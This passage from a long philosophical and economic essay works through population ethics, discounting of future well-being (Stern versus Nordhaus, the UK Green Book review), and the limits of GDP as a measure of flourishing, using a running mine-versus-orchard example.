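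The step from 4 to 5 requires showing that population 4 is at least as good as population 5. By assumption, ten people at 100 are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4. Those 2,020 people are at least as good as population 5, because they are all equally well off and have a higher total welfare. So the ten people alone are at least as good as population 5. If population 4 were worse than population 5, it would also be worse than the ten people alone, so adding the eleven people at 4 would be bad. But then adding 2,010 people at 3 must be at least as bad, which makes population 4 at least as good as population 5 and contradicts the supposition that it is worse.

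It follows that population 1 is at least as good as population 5. But both contain 2,020 people, and everyone in population 5 is better off than anyone in population 1. Population 5 must therefore be better, so the conditions contradict each other.

### Which condition to give up

One response is to accept the repugnant conclusion, as philosophers such as Torbjörn Tännsjö have done for decades. They can point out that people are bad at imagining large numbers. In one study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people offered about the same amount of money to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. Someone whose sympathy doesn't grow with the number of birds may also misjudge the value of a population of nine trillion. This is a reason to distrust the intuition against the repugnant conclusion, but it doesn't support the total view.

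In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 29 co-authors in all, including Ng, Broome and Tännsjö, make the more modest claim that a theory doesn't have to avoid the repugnant conclusion to be adequate. According to *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, a summary of the paper, some of the co-authors believe the conclusion, some are unsure about it, and some think it makes no sense. Their statement makes it hard to dismiss a theory just by showing that it implies the repugnant conclusion, though a joint statement isn't an argument.

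The other views also have versions of the problem. Suppose a million people already exist at a welfare level of −100. Adding a million people at 1 raises the average to −49.5, while adding ten people at 100 hardly changes it. So on the average view, it is better to add the million lives that are barely worth living than the ten excellent ones.

But accepting the repugnant conclusion leaves another problem. On the total view, a population with any number of people in horrible suffering can be better than one full of excellent lives, if it also contains enough lives barely worth living. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls this the very repugnant conclusion. He proves a second theorem that replaces the condition ruling out the repugnant conclusion with one ruling out the very repugnant conclusion. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion because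 large numbers are hard to imagine could accept this one for the same reason, but fewer people will want to.

Another response is to accept that some populations can't be ranked. The proof of the first theorem fails without the assumption that, for any two populations, one is better or they are equally good. For example, someone might think every critical level from 0 to 15 is reasonable and call one plan better only if it is better at all of them. She could not rank the mine and the orchard, because which one is better changes at a critical level of 5. Arrhenius replies that if well-being is all that matters and we can compare it between people, it is unclear why an excellent population should be incomparable with a drab one. His second theorem doesn't assume that all populations can be ranked.

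That theorem assumes that we can get from any level of well-being to any other in a finite number of small steps. A philosopher who thinks, as Kraut does, that no amount of a lower good can match a higher one can reject that assumption and satisfy all the conditions. But they then face Kraut's problem of where to draw the line between lower and higher goods.

More drastically, one could deny that "better than" is transitive, which would allow the five populations to be ranked in a circle. Arrhenius argues that the problem would return in another form, because he can restate the theorems as claims about what people ought to choose, and then in some situations everything a person could do is wrong.

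Unlike Arrow's theorem, which we can avoid by learning more about people's well-being, Arrhenius's theorem holds even if we know exactly how well off everyone is. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley has used it to argue against giving AI systems a single fixed objective.

In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) later returned to a revised person-affecting view, which treats existing with a good life as a benefit even though the person would not otherwise have been worse off. One outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. The orchard would benefit Nils by 60, and the mine would benefit Cleo by 30, which solves the non-identity problem. Large benefits to each person can also outweigh tiny benefits to a vast number, so Parfit can resist the repugnant conclusion.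 But the two standards conflict in the valley. The mine benefits Ana, Cleo and the four others by 100 in total, while the orchard benefits Ben and Nils by 80, so the mine does more good in total and the orchard does more for each person it benefits. Choosing between them still requires deciding how much each standard matters.

Some decisions don't depend on these disputes. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* suggests that, given the facts, all the rival theories might recommend the same climate policy. If the mine harmed Cleo and the four others badly enough, for instance by leaving them all in agony, every view except the one that ignores them would favour the orchard.

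### What people think

Most people in the surveys by Caviola and colleagues don't seem to be neutral about creating happy people, though moral philosophers often call that neutrality intuitive. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person, on a scale where 4 meant equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. The happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one made it worse. This fits neither neutrality nor the asymmetry, the view that adding unhappy people is bad but adding happy people is neutral. A second experiment with 369 people found the same pattern, both for an empty world and for one that already held ten billion people.

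An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears had a similar result. He asked participants whether a child's future happiness or suffering mattered to a couple's decision about having the child. Nearly three quarters said both mattered, and 15 per cent said only the suffering did.

These results don't show that people think anyone ought to have children. A person can believe that a happy child would make the world better and still leave the decision entirely to the parents. Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in the finding when he evaluated the research for the Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews. He expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose, and thinks more of them might accept the asymmetry if it let them avoid a repugnant conclusion.

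People gave more weight to suffering than to happiness when they judged a whole population. When the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured, participants thought that about 75 per cent had to be happy for the world to be worth having. This might only be because torture is more intense than love. But when the researchers said that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense, the average answer was still about 62 per cent. The most common answer, however, was 51 per cent, which means many participants weighed the two equally.

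The participants' views on totals and averages were mixed. Most preferred 100,000 people at a wellbeing level of 90 to 1,000 people at 100, as a supporter of the total view would. But they preferred the 1,000 people at 100 to any larger population at 50, even one of a billion. That resembles the response Parfit expected to the repugnant conclusion, although that conclusion concerns lives barely worth living, which are far worse than lives at 50.

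In the strangest result, participants tended to think that a civilisation of 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 would be better if it also contained 1,000 people at −90. Philosophers use cases like this to argue against the average view, because it implies this conclusion, which they consider mistaken. Yet when asked in general terms, the same participants said it was bad for unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than average. Perhaps some participants were judging which civilisation they would rather be born into.

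Asking people to think carefully moved their answers somewhat towards the total view, which gives that view a little support, but the answers were still inconsistent. In the study comparing 1,000 people at 100 with larger populations, the researchers excluded about a quarter of the participants for misunderstanding what zero meant on the scale. The surveys are useful evidence against the claim that neutrality is common sense, but poor evidence about which view is true, because no view could agree with all of the answers.

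### Too few people

For most of the twentieth century, public debate about population focused on overpopulation. In *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and his fellow economist Michael Geruso argue that having too few people is the greater danger. According to Publishers Weekly, they forecast that the population will peak at about ten billion within a few decades and then fall steeply. Karpf's *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* gives the American birth rate as 1.6 children per couple. If that became the rate everywhere, each generation would be about four fifths the size of the one before, and a population of ten billion would fall to about one billion in ten generations.

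Part of their case is that people are useful to one another. According to a review in Reason, they expect a shrinking world to stagnate because fewer people would have fewer ideas, and everyone benefits from other people's discoveries. They also deny that depopulation would help the environment. These arguments don't require the total view, since even someone who cares only about average wellbeing has a reason to want more inventors if they make everyone's life better.

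Spears and Geruso also think it is good in itself for more people to live good lives. This part of their case does depend on population ethics. A defender of neutrality can accept everything they say about innovation and still deny that a smaller population is worse just because some happy people never exist.

One reviewer quoted by Book Marks found the book convincing but thought it exaggerated how immediate the problem is and underestimated people's ability to solve it. The argument about ideas seems open to that objection. The number of inventors depends on how many people are well educated as well as how many are born, so a smaller population that educated more of its children well might invent just as much. That could make up for a moderate decline in population, but not for one that continued indefinitely.

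*Review of After the Spike by Dean Spears and Michael Geruso* describes the choice as one between a population that keeps shrinking and one that stays stable. Spears and Geruso favour stabilising it but admit that they know of no policy that has permanently raised a country's birth rate. According to the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts' *Making the Case for People*, they don't ask anyone to have a large family. The total view gives no clear reason to stop at a stable size, since a larger population would be better whenever the extra people had good lives and their gains were at least as large as any losses to others.

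## How much weight later flourishing gets

The orchard's lead of 180 to 160 depends on counting Cleo's well-being in full, although she won't be born for fifty years. Governments routinely give later benefits less weight, and some philosophers think they are right to. But many of the usual reasons concern money and goods and don't apply to well-being. We can consider timing separately by assuming that Cleo will exist whatever the valley decides and leaving out the four extra people.

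### Later goods and later well-being

Suppose £1,000 can go either to Ana today or to Cleo when she grows up. If Cleo will be much richer than Ana, the money will do less for her, which is a good reason to give it to Ana. But Cleo's wealth is no reason to think that her toothache will matter less than an equally bad one of Ana's.

Economists call giving less weight to later benefits discounting, and the discount rate is the percentage by which the weight falls each year. In 1928 the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. The rule that now bears his name gives the discount rate for goods:

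r = δ + ηg

- r is the yearly fall in the weight of an extra pound of consumption
- δ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly fall in the weight of well-being itself
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person
- η is how fast an extra pound loses its value as people get richer

If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from an extra pound, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

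The rule comes from comparing an extra pound next year with an extra pound now. People next year will be g per cent richer, so the pound will add about η times g per cent less to their well-being. That gain also counts for δ per cent less because it comes a year later. Small percentages roughly add up, so next year's pound gets about δ + ηg per cent less weight than a pound now.

If people are getting poorer, g is negative, and later goods may deserve more weight than present ones. A supporter of the priority view may also choose a higher η than someone who adds up well-being, because the priority view gives extra weight to the poorer person's gain, which is already larger.

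### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these numbers is between the economists Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006, and William Nordhaus. Stern recommended large cuts in emissions soon, and Nordhaus recommended starting with smaller ones.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of £1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
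| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4,700 |

A benefit a century away is worth over fifty times as much at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. Their different rates of pure time preference (δ) account for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two discount rates, although people often describe the disagreement as being about δ. Using Stern's δ would have lowered Nordhaus's discount rate only from 5.5 to 4.1 per cent.

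Stern chose δ on ethical grounds. He thought well-being should count equally whenever it occurs, and used 0.1 per cent only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose his values to match the returns investors earn. If other investments earn 5.5 per cent, he argued, a climate policy that earns 1.4 per cent leaves later people poorer than they could have been. This is a good reason to compare climate policy with other investments, as long as somebody will make those investments and pass on the proceeds, but it doesn't show that later people's well-being matters less. Interest rates partly reflect how impatient people are about their own lives, and people not yet born have no influence on those rates.

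### Cleo's fifty years

Let v be the weight of Cleo's well-being, where 1 means that it counts as much as Ana's or Ben's. The mine's total is 90 + 40 + 30v and the orchard's is 60 + 60 + 60v. The orchard wins if

120 + 60v > 130 + 30v

which means that 30v must be more than 10, so v must be more than one third. At a yearly rate of δ, her weight after fifty years is 1 ÷ (1 + δ)⁵⁰. This equals one third when 1 + δ is the fiftieth root of 3, or about 1.022. The orchard therefore wins at any rate below about 2.2 per cent.

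| Pure time preference | Cleo's weight | Mine | Orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 160 | 180 |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 0.95 | 158.5 | 177.1 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 0.48 | 144.3 | 148.5 |
| 3% | 0.23 | 136.8 | 133.7 |

Stern and Nordhaus would both keep the orchard. If Cleo were born in a hundred years instead of fifty, the dividing line would fall to about 1.1 per cent, and Nordhaus, at his rate, would choose the mine.

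Cleo's scores of 30 and 60 already reflect how rich she will be and how much good her income does her, so discounting them by the whole of r, which includes ηg, would count her wealth against her twice. An official could easily make this mistake. At 5.5 per cent, it would reduce her weight to only 0.07, and the calculation would clearly favour the mine.

### The case for treating all times alike

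The British philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 that the time at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness, judged from no particular person's point of view. Ramsey likewise called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later, and blamed the practice on a weak imagination.

In 1992 Parfit and the American economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine learning, at twenty-one, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Even a low rate of pure time preference could have justified her choice, since at 1 per cent a year one death two thousand years ago would have counted for more than 400 million deaths today. Parfit also compared time with distance, arguing that nobody thinks an injury matters a little less for every mile between us and the victim.

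A discount rate that falls towards zero after a century or two would avoid the Cleopatra result, but its defenders would still have to explain why time matters during the first century. Cowen and Parfit argued that the usual explanations each concern something that is only correlated with time. For example, later effects are often harder to predict. That is a reason to discount effects for being uncertain rather than for being later, since some later effects, such as the decay of nuclear waste, are easier to predict than next year's election.

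### Reasons to favour the present

The chance of extinction is the strongest reason for a positive discount rate, but discounting for it isn't pure time preference. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year, there is about a 95 per cent chance that people will still exist in fifty years, so Cleo's expected well-being falls by about 5 per cent. The mine would be better only if this risk were over 2 per cent a year, which would leave only about one chance in three that people will still exist by then. If the policy itself affects the risk, the calculation also has to include that effect, whereas a fixed rate would treat the risk as unavoidable.

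People also have special ties to those close to them in time. Most parents care more about their children than about strangers in the year 2300, and few philosophers think they should stop. This might allow Ana to favour her own grandchildren. It gives little support to discounting later flourishing by a percentage every year for ever, because she has no closer tie to strangers born in 2300 than to strangers born in 2400. Special ties also seem to matter more for giving benefits than for causing harm. For example, Ana may leave her money to her daughter, but she may not poison a stranger's well to save her daughter trouble.

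Arrow raised a more serious difficulty, which is how much a zero rate could ask of people alive now. Suppose every pound invested earns the same return for ever. In the standard model, the best share of income to save is then

(r − δ) ÷ (η × r)

where r is the return on investment. If δ is zero, this comes to 1 ÷ η, so with an η of 1.5 people should save two thirds of everything they earn. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that Stern's values, with a return of 4 per cent, imply saving 97.5 per cent. No country saves anything like that, and it would leave the present generation miserable for the sake of people who will be far richer.

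One solution is to raise η. With an η of 3 and no pure time preference, the share falls to a third, because extra money does rich descendants so little good. Parfit and Cowen argued instead that if we think no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, we should say so directly. They objected that discounting also gives less weight to grave harms to later people that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice. Arrow himself thought that people may reasonably put themselves ahead of others to some extent, and that each generation may do the same. This is a plausible view of what morality demands, but someone can accept it and still think that Cleo's well-being is worth exactly as much as Ana's.

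### What experts and governments use

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts on the discount rate for long-term public projects. They recommended rates from 0 to 10 per cent, with a mean of 2.27 and a median of 2, and over three quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. For pure time preference alone, the mean answer was 1.1 per cent, the median was 0.5 and the most common answer was zero.

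Most of the experts didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule. Their mean answers were 1.35 for η and 1.7 per cent for growth, which with a δ of 1.1 per cent would give a rate of about 3.4 per cent, well above what they recommended. So the experts agreed on 2 per cent without agreeing on the reasons for it. A person who thinks later well-being counts equally and one who doesn't can both accept that rate.

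British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) when they propose significant public spending. The Treasury updated the book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), the headline discount rate fell from 3.5 to 3 per cent, and ministers accepted 15 of an independent review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, show how the old rate broke down: 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 for growth and 1 for catastrophes. They recommended an η of 1.25 and a growth rate of 1.5 per cent, and subtracted 0.5 for the possibility of rare economic disasters:

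0.5 + (1.25 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 1.875

After comparing this with bond yields, their own survey and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2 per cent. They then added 1 percentage point because public projects tend to pay off most when people are doing well. Projects that pay off most when people are doing badly, such as preparing for pandemics, would get a rate of 1.5 per cent. This fits the reasoning behind the Ramsey rule, since a pound is worth most when people are poor.

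CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, responded to the review with *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, which argued for setting pure time preference at zero because any higher value is hard to justify morally. Freeman and Groom kept 0.5 per cent but, for projects affecting later generations, recommended also showing the undiscounted benefits for each year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. At 0.5 per cent, Cleo's weight is 0.78 and the orchard is clearly the better choice.

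American guidance has moved the other way. In 2023 the Biden administration adopted guidance that set a discount rate of 2 per cent for judging regulations. Cordes (2026), an economist who had reviewed the draft, notes that the government rescinded this guidance in January 2025. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, this restored the 2003 guidance, which uses 3 per cent for effects on consumption and 7 per cent for effects on investment. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by the White House budget director (Vought 2025), also restored the 1992 guidance for federal programmes, which sets a standard rate of 7 per cent. A benefit of $1 million in fifty years is worth about $372,000 today at 2 per cent, $228,000 at 3 per cent and $34,000 at 7 per cent.

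The 7 per cent discount rate is an estimate of what private investment earns, not a judgment by American officials that the well-being of someone born in fifty years is worth a thirtieth of their own. But a regulation that would mainly benefit that person may still fail the cost-benefit test.

### Where to stop counting

A planner who considers only the next thirty years will leave Cleo out and choose the mine by 130 to 120. A cut-off like this gives well-being full weight until a certain date and none afterwards. People who defend it don't claim that later well-being matters less; they want to avoid guessing about it.

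Lowering the rate for later years is less abrupt. Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5 per cent from year 31 and 2.25 per cent from year 76, mainly because long-run economic growth is uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent. A pound received in ten years is then worth either 91p or 61p today, and the average of 76p corresponds to a rate of about 2.8 per cent. A pound received in two hundred years is worth either about 14p or almost nothing, and the average of 7p corresponds to a rate of about 1.3 per cent. The low rate dominates the average over long periods because the high rate leaves hardly any value. This argument does not depend on any view about pure time preference.

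Freeman and Groom recommended no standard discount rate beyond 125 years, because tiny changes in assumptions make too much difference. A benefit two hundred years away is worth 2.7 times as much today at a rate of 2 per cent as at 2.5 per cent. They recommended that officials instead work out directly how such a project affects people's welfare. This is more honest than relying on a formula, but it leaves the choice of δ to whoever does the analysis.

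### Futures without end

If the future might go on for ever, adding up its well-being fails in a different way. Suppose every generation has a well-being of 60 in one endless future and 61 in another. The second is clearly better, but both totals are infinite, so we can't rank the two futures by comparing them.

We can rank these two futures by asking whether one's running total stays ahead of the other's from some date onwards. But two totals may keep overtaking each other, so that neither future takes a lasting lead. For example, one future could be a point ahead at the end of every even century and a point behind at the end of every odd one.

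Treating all generations alike also conflicts with caring whether they do well. Suppose generations alternate forever between well-being levels of 1 and 0. Raising a single generation from 0 to 1 would benefit someone without harming anyone, so the new future should be better. But each future contains infinitely many generations at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so we can pair every generation in one with an equally well-off generation in the other. If it makes no difference which generation has which level, the two futures are equally good.

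A weaker kind of impartiality, which lets us swap only a finite number of generations, avoids this result. But Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that a complete ranking can't satisfy even this weaker kind and also count every improvement, if tiny changes in well-being must never make the ranking jump.

Pure time preference makes the total finite even if the future never ends. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, 60 points a year for ever add up to 6,060, counting this year. But the total is finite only because distant people get almost no weight, and convenience is no evidence that they matter so little. A constant risk of extinction would also keep the expected total finite, but not for anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that the future will never end, because a small chance of an infinite total still has an infinite expected value.

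### Effects nobody can foresee

A more ordinary problem is that nobody knows what the mine will lead to. It will affect who is born, and one of those people's descendants might cure a disease or start a war. These effects could easily matter more than anything that happens to Ana, Ben and Cleo.

One answer is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. We have no more reason to expect a tyrant from the mine than from the orchard, so the possibility shouldn't affect the choice. This works for pure accidents of who happens to be born. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has pointed out that it works less well when we have real reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. The mine's income might pay for schools that benefit the valley for centuries, or it might attract corruption that lasts just as long. These possibilities differ in kind, so it would be a coincidence if they balanced exactly.

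Discounting is a poor way of dealing with our ignorance of remote effects, because it gives them little weight even when we can foresee them, as with nuclear waste.

### Survival and the quality of the future

If later well-being counts in full, most of what is at stake in our decisions may lie in the distant future. Many people who accept this conclude that ensuring humanity's survival matters most. The philosopher William MacAskill challenges that priority in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. He treats the expected value of the future as S multiplied by F, where S is the chance that we survive and F is how good the future will be if we do, as a share of the best that is feasible. He calls F "flourishing", though it describes a whole civilisation and not a person's life.

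Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with S still at 80 per cent, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

The argument can hold even if catastrophe is likely, though MacAskill says it doesn't go through for people who think catastrophe is very likely. The gain from perfecting the future is larger whenever S is greater than F, so if F is 10 per cent, a survival chance of only 20 per cent is enough. The argument depends more on F being low, and F is much harder to estimate, partly because it depends on population ethics. A pleasant future confined to one planet might come close to the best on the average view but achieve a tiny fraction of what is feasible on the total view, because so many more good lives could have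 existed.

The calculation also shows only how much there is to gain, not how much anyone can do about it. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* objected that it is hard to find anything that reliably makes the distant future better, and that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most reliable options. MacAskill accepts that any particular attempt to improve the future may turn out badly, and says that if his argument fails, it will be for this reason.

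He warns against aiming at a detailed utopia, since some utopian movements of the twentieth century did enormous harm. He would aim instead for a society that runs little risk of catastrophe, lets people with different moral views thrive, and keeps many futures open. This goal is easier to support than a detailed utopia when we don't know what the best future is. But most people who want humanity to survive already want much of this, so the two priorities may differ less in practice than a factor of 36 suggests.

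## Why wealth is not flourishing, and when it can stand in for it

In the last row of the valley's table, the total yearly income of the living is 200,000 with the mine and 140,000 with the orchard. Someone who judged the two plans by income could choose the mine without saying what makes a life go well, whether Cleo counts or how much weight her well-being gets. That explains much of the appeal of measuring success in money.

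### The money-making life

Aristotle considered several kinds of life that people take to be the best, and dismissed the life of making money in a sentence. He describes it as "contrary to nature" in one translation and "undertaken under compulsion" in another, *The Nicomachean Ethics of Aristotle*. He argued that wealth can't be the highest good because it is only a means. Wealth is the aim of managing a household, as ships are the aim of shipbuilding, but Aristotle thought such aims rank below the aim of any master art they serve.

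This argument doesn't show that wealth is unimportant, or how much of it a good life needs. The miser, who wants money but never spends it, is also an apparent counterexample. Mill thought that money could become part of such a person's happiness, and a desire theorist who counts every desire has to agree that the hoard is good for the miser. Aristotle would say the miser is mistaken about what money is for. Most people would agree, but that is a judgement about what is valuable, and it doesn't follow from the fact that people usually want money for what it buys.

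A more plausible rival view is that financial security is itself part of a good life. Reichlin's conditions for a good seemed to admit a secure income, and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) lists "material conditions and work" beside health and education as a domain of current well-being. But the group includes it mainly because people without enough money can't make real choices or plan ahead, which makes money a means. Security also doesn't depend on wealth alone, since a monk whose monastery will feed and nurse him until he dies is secure without owning anything, while a rich man who expects to lose everything in a crash may be neither secure nor calm. Security could therefore belong on a list of goods even if wealth doesn't.

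### What the same money does for different people

Suppose two women each have £20,000 a year, but one needs a wheelchair and spends £6,000 a year on the chair, its repairs and adapted taxis. She has £14,000 left for everything else. Sen used cases like this to show that equal incomes can leave people with very unequal opportunities. A conversion factor is a personal or social circumstance that affects how much a person can do with a given resource. Her disability is one, and steps at a library entrance are another.

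An economist could correct for the £6,000 by counting her income as £14,000. That works for costs that money can cover, but no payment to her will replace the ramp she needs to get up the steps. Sen also pointed out that disability often makes it harder both to earn an income and to use one. He cited research by the economist Wiebke Kuklys, who found that about 18 per cent of people in Britain were below the poverty line, compared with 23 per cent of people in families with a disabled member. The second figure rose to 47 per cent once she allowed for the extra costs of disability.

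Extra money also does less good the more a person already has. Suppose Ana would earn 160,000 and Ben 40,000 with the mine, while each would earn 70,000 with the orchard. In money, Ana's gain of 90,000 from the mine is three times Ben's loss of 30,000. But if doubling someone's income does the same amount of good at any level, her gain is only about one and a half times his loss, which matches the 30 points she gains and the 20 he loses. If the benefit of extra money falls faster, with an η of 2, his loss is a third larger than her gain. The mine's total income is 200,000 under either assumption, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

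Some goods are valuable mainly because other people have less of them. If ten families want the three houses beside the best school and everyone's income doubles, the same three families will probably get them at a higher price. Adam Smith noticed something similar in 1776 when he wrote that a day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Sen concluded that a person may need more money in a richer society just to take part in it without shame. People therefore spend some of their higher incomes on keeping up with those around them.

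Some goods have no price, such as clean air, a friend's company or a father's care for his children. Prices also reflect how much people can pay. A rich man may pay more for a bottle of wine than a poor woman can pay for her medicine, but that doesn't mean the wine does more good.

### What GDP counts

Income is what a person receives over a period, such as a year, while wealth is what she owns at a given moment, minus her debts. A widow with a large house and a tiny pension has plenty of wealth and little income. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. "Final" excludes the flour a baker buys, because the price of the bread already includes it. "Gross" means that GDP is measured without subtracting the wear on machines or the loss of forests, so a country can raise its GDP for years by using up what it owns.

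The American version began with the Great Depression. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette believed that more federal spending would help end the Depression, but the government lacked the figures to decide where to spend it. The Senate asked for a report in 1932. The economist Simon Kuznets was in full charge of the resulting study, the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934).

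Kuznets left out unpaid work in the home, which he considered part of family life rather than the nation's business life, and illegal trade such as bootlegging. GDP still omits most unpaid care. The British economist A. C. Pigou had already noticed that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper, because she then does the same work without wages. GDP also omits leisure and doesn't measure how income is distributed. But it counts much of the spending people would rather not need, such as repairs after a flood.

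Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* quotes Kuznets's warnings about how people would use his figures. He thought exact numbers made a complicated thing look simpler than it was. He objected to inferring that welfare falls 30 per cent when national income does, or that a nation with twice another's income is twice as well off. Such statements, he wrote, are true only with "a host of 'ifs'". The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP quotes his best-known line, that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred" from its income.

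Kuznets thought that income and welfare were related, which critics of GDP often leave out. An obituary, *Simon Kuznets 1901–1985*, explains that he saw national income estimates as indicators of changes in economic welfare, and therefore took great care over what to include. Columbia University Press' *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences* adds that he wanted the concept to cover the satisfaction people get from their work, but settled for income received and consumed because nobody could measure that satisfaction. In 1937 he wrote that it would be valuable to subtract whatever does a nation a disservice, including all spending on arms. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle, who explains that this view lost because welfare was "a peacetime luxury". So Kuznets's complaint was partly that the official figure measured welfare badly,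 and he would have liked a better one.

Governments first wanted GDP to measure production, and it is still useful for that. A finance minister in a recession needs to know how far production has fallen, which a survey of friendship can't measure. Higher output has also paid for hospitals and schools. But a rise in GDP doesn't prove that people's lives are going better.

### Thirty-one indicators and no headline number

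In 2009 a commission under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi argued that official statistics should focus less on production and more on people's well-being. It also wanted separate measures of how well people live now and whether they can continue to live that well. It compared a single number for both to a car gauge that adds the speed to the fuel left in the tank.

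In May 2025, the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of experts to recommend a limited number of indicators that could complement GDP. The group's final report, published in May 2026, proposes 31 indicators, close to half of them from the UN's existing development goals. They include healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, murders, fine particles in city air and the share of wealth that the richest 1 per cent own. The indicators cover four areas: peace, human rights and the planet; people's lives today; inequality; and the assets that later well-being depends on.

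A government can't judge from a set of indicators whether the country is better off when life expectancy and loneliness both rise. The group wanted a headline number that would show this, but its members could not agree on one. One possibility they described adjusts household income per person for inequality. The other also makes deductions where health or the environment falls short of a benchmark. Under the second, if a country had an income of 30,000 per person and lost a tenth of that for inequality and a fifth of the remainder for poor health, its score would be 30,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 21,600.

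The second number would be better than income alone, but somebody has to decide whether poor health lowers the score by a fifth or by a half. The group calls equal weights essentially arbitrary and suggests taking the weights for this index from people's own preferences. That amounts to adopting a desire theory of well-being, which has problems when people want things out of ignorance or come to want less. The need to choose weights also explains why the experts could agree on 31 indicators but not on one, since people can accept a list without agreeing on how much each item matters.

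Governments haven't settled the matter either. According to the United Nations (2026), more than 160 submissions went into a paper it circulated to member states on 4 September. Some participants want no headline number, some want a few, and some want a single index. Talks led by Spain and Malaysia resumed on 10 November to negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

### Pricing assets by the good they do

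The strongest case for using wealth to measure how well people will live comes from economists who reject GDP for this purpose. In the early 2000s, Partha Dasgupta, Karl-Göran Mäler and Kenneth Arrow showed that wealth can track social well-being if we count the right assets at the right prices.

They define social well-being, V, as the discounted sum of present and future well-being. If U₀ is everyone's total well-being this year, U₁ next year's and so on, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, then

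V = U₀ + U₁ ÷ (1 + δ) + U₂ ÷ (1 + δ)² + …

Future well-being depends on what people inherit, including machines and roads (produced capital), health and skills (human capital), and soil, forests and a stable climate (natural capital). It also depends on how people use these things, so the economists assume a forecast of how institutions, which may be wasteful or corrupt, will use whatever assets there are. Given that forecast, a change in any asset changes V by some amount.

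An asset's shadow price is the gain in V from one more unit of it, whatever its market price. If K₁ to Kₙ are the quantities of the assets and p₁ to pₙ their shadow prices, then for small changes

change in V = p₁ × (change in K₁) + p₂ × (change in K₂) + … + pₙ × (change in Kₙ)

Inclusive wealth is the value of all the assets at these prices. The right-hand side is the change in inclusive wealth at fixed prices, so inclusive wealth rises exactly when V does.

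The result is close to being true by definition, because each price already says how much V will change. Its value lies in how little it assumes about the economy. Earlier work that linked national income to welfare, such as Martin Weitzman's in 1976, supposed that the economy was following the best possible path, which no real economy does. Still, the theorem needs several assumptions:

- The list of assets includes everything that affects V. If technology improves by itself, or a country's export prices rise, the calculation needs an extra term for the passage of time.
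- V changes smoothly with each asset, so losing a little more forest never causes a sudden collapse.
- The changes are small. For a long period, we have to add up many small changes and use the prices that hold at each step.
- The population stays the same size, or we count it as a further asset with its own shadow price.

Suppose that over a year a country's produced capital rises by 10 units with a shadow price of 1, while its forest shrinks by 4 units with a shadow price of 3. The change in inclusive wealth is

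(10 × 1) − (4 × 3) = −2

The country is worse off by 2. Its GDP may well have grown, because the new machines produce more and the timber counted as output when its owners sold it. Valuing the assets at market prices might also miss the loss. If a unit of forest sells for only 1 as timber, the country seems to have gained 10 − 4 = 6. The country is worse off only if the price of forest is above 2.5, so the conclusion depends on whether 3 is right.

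### What the prices presuppose

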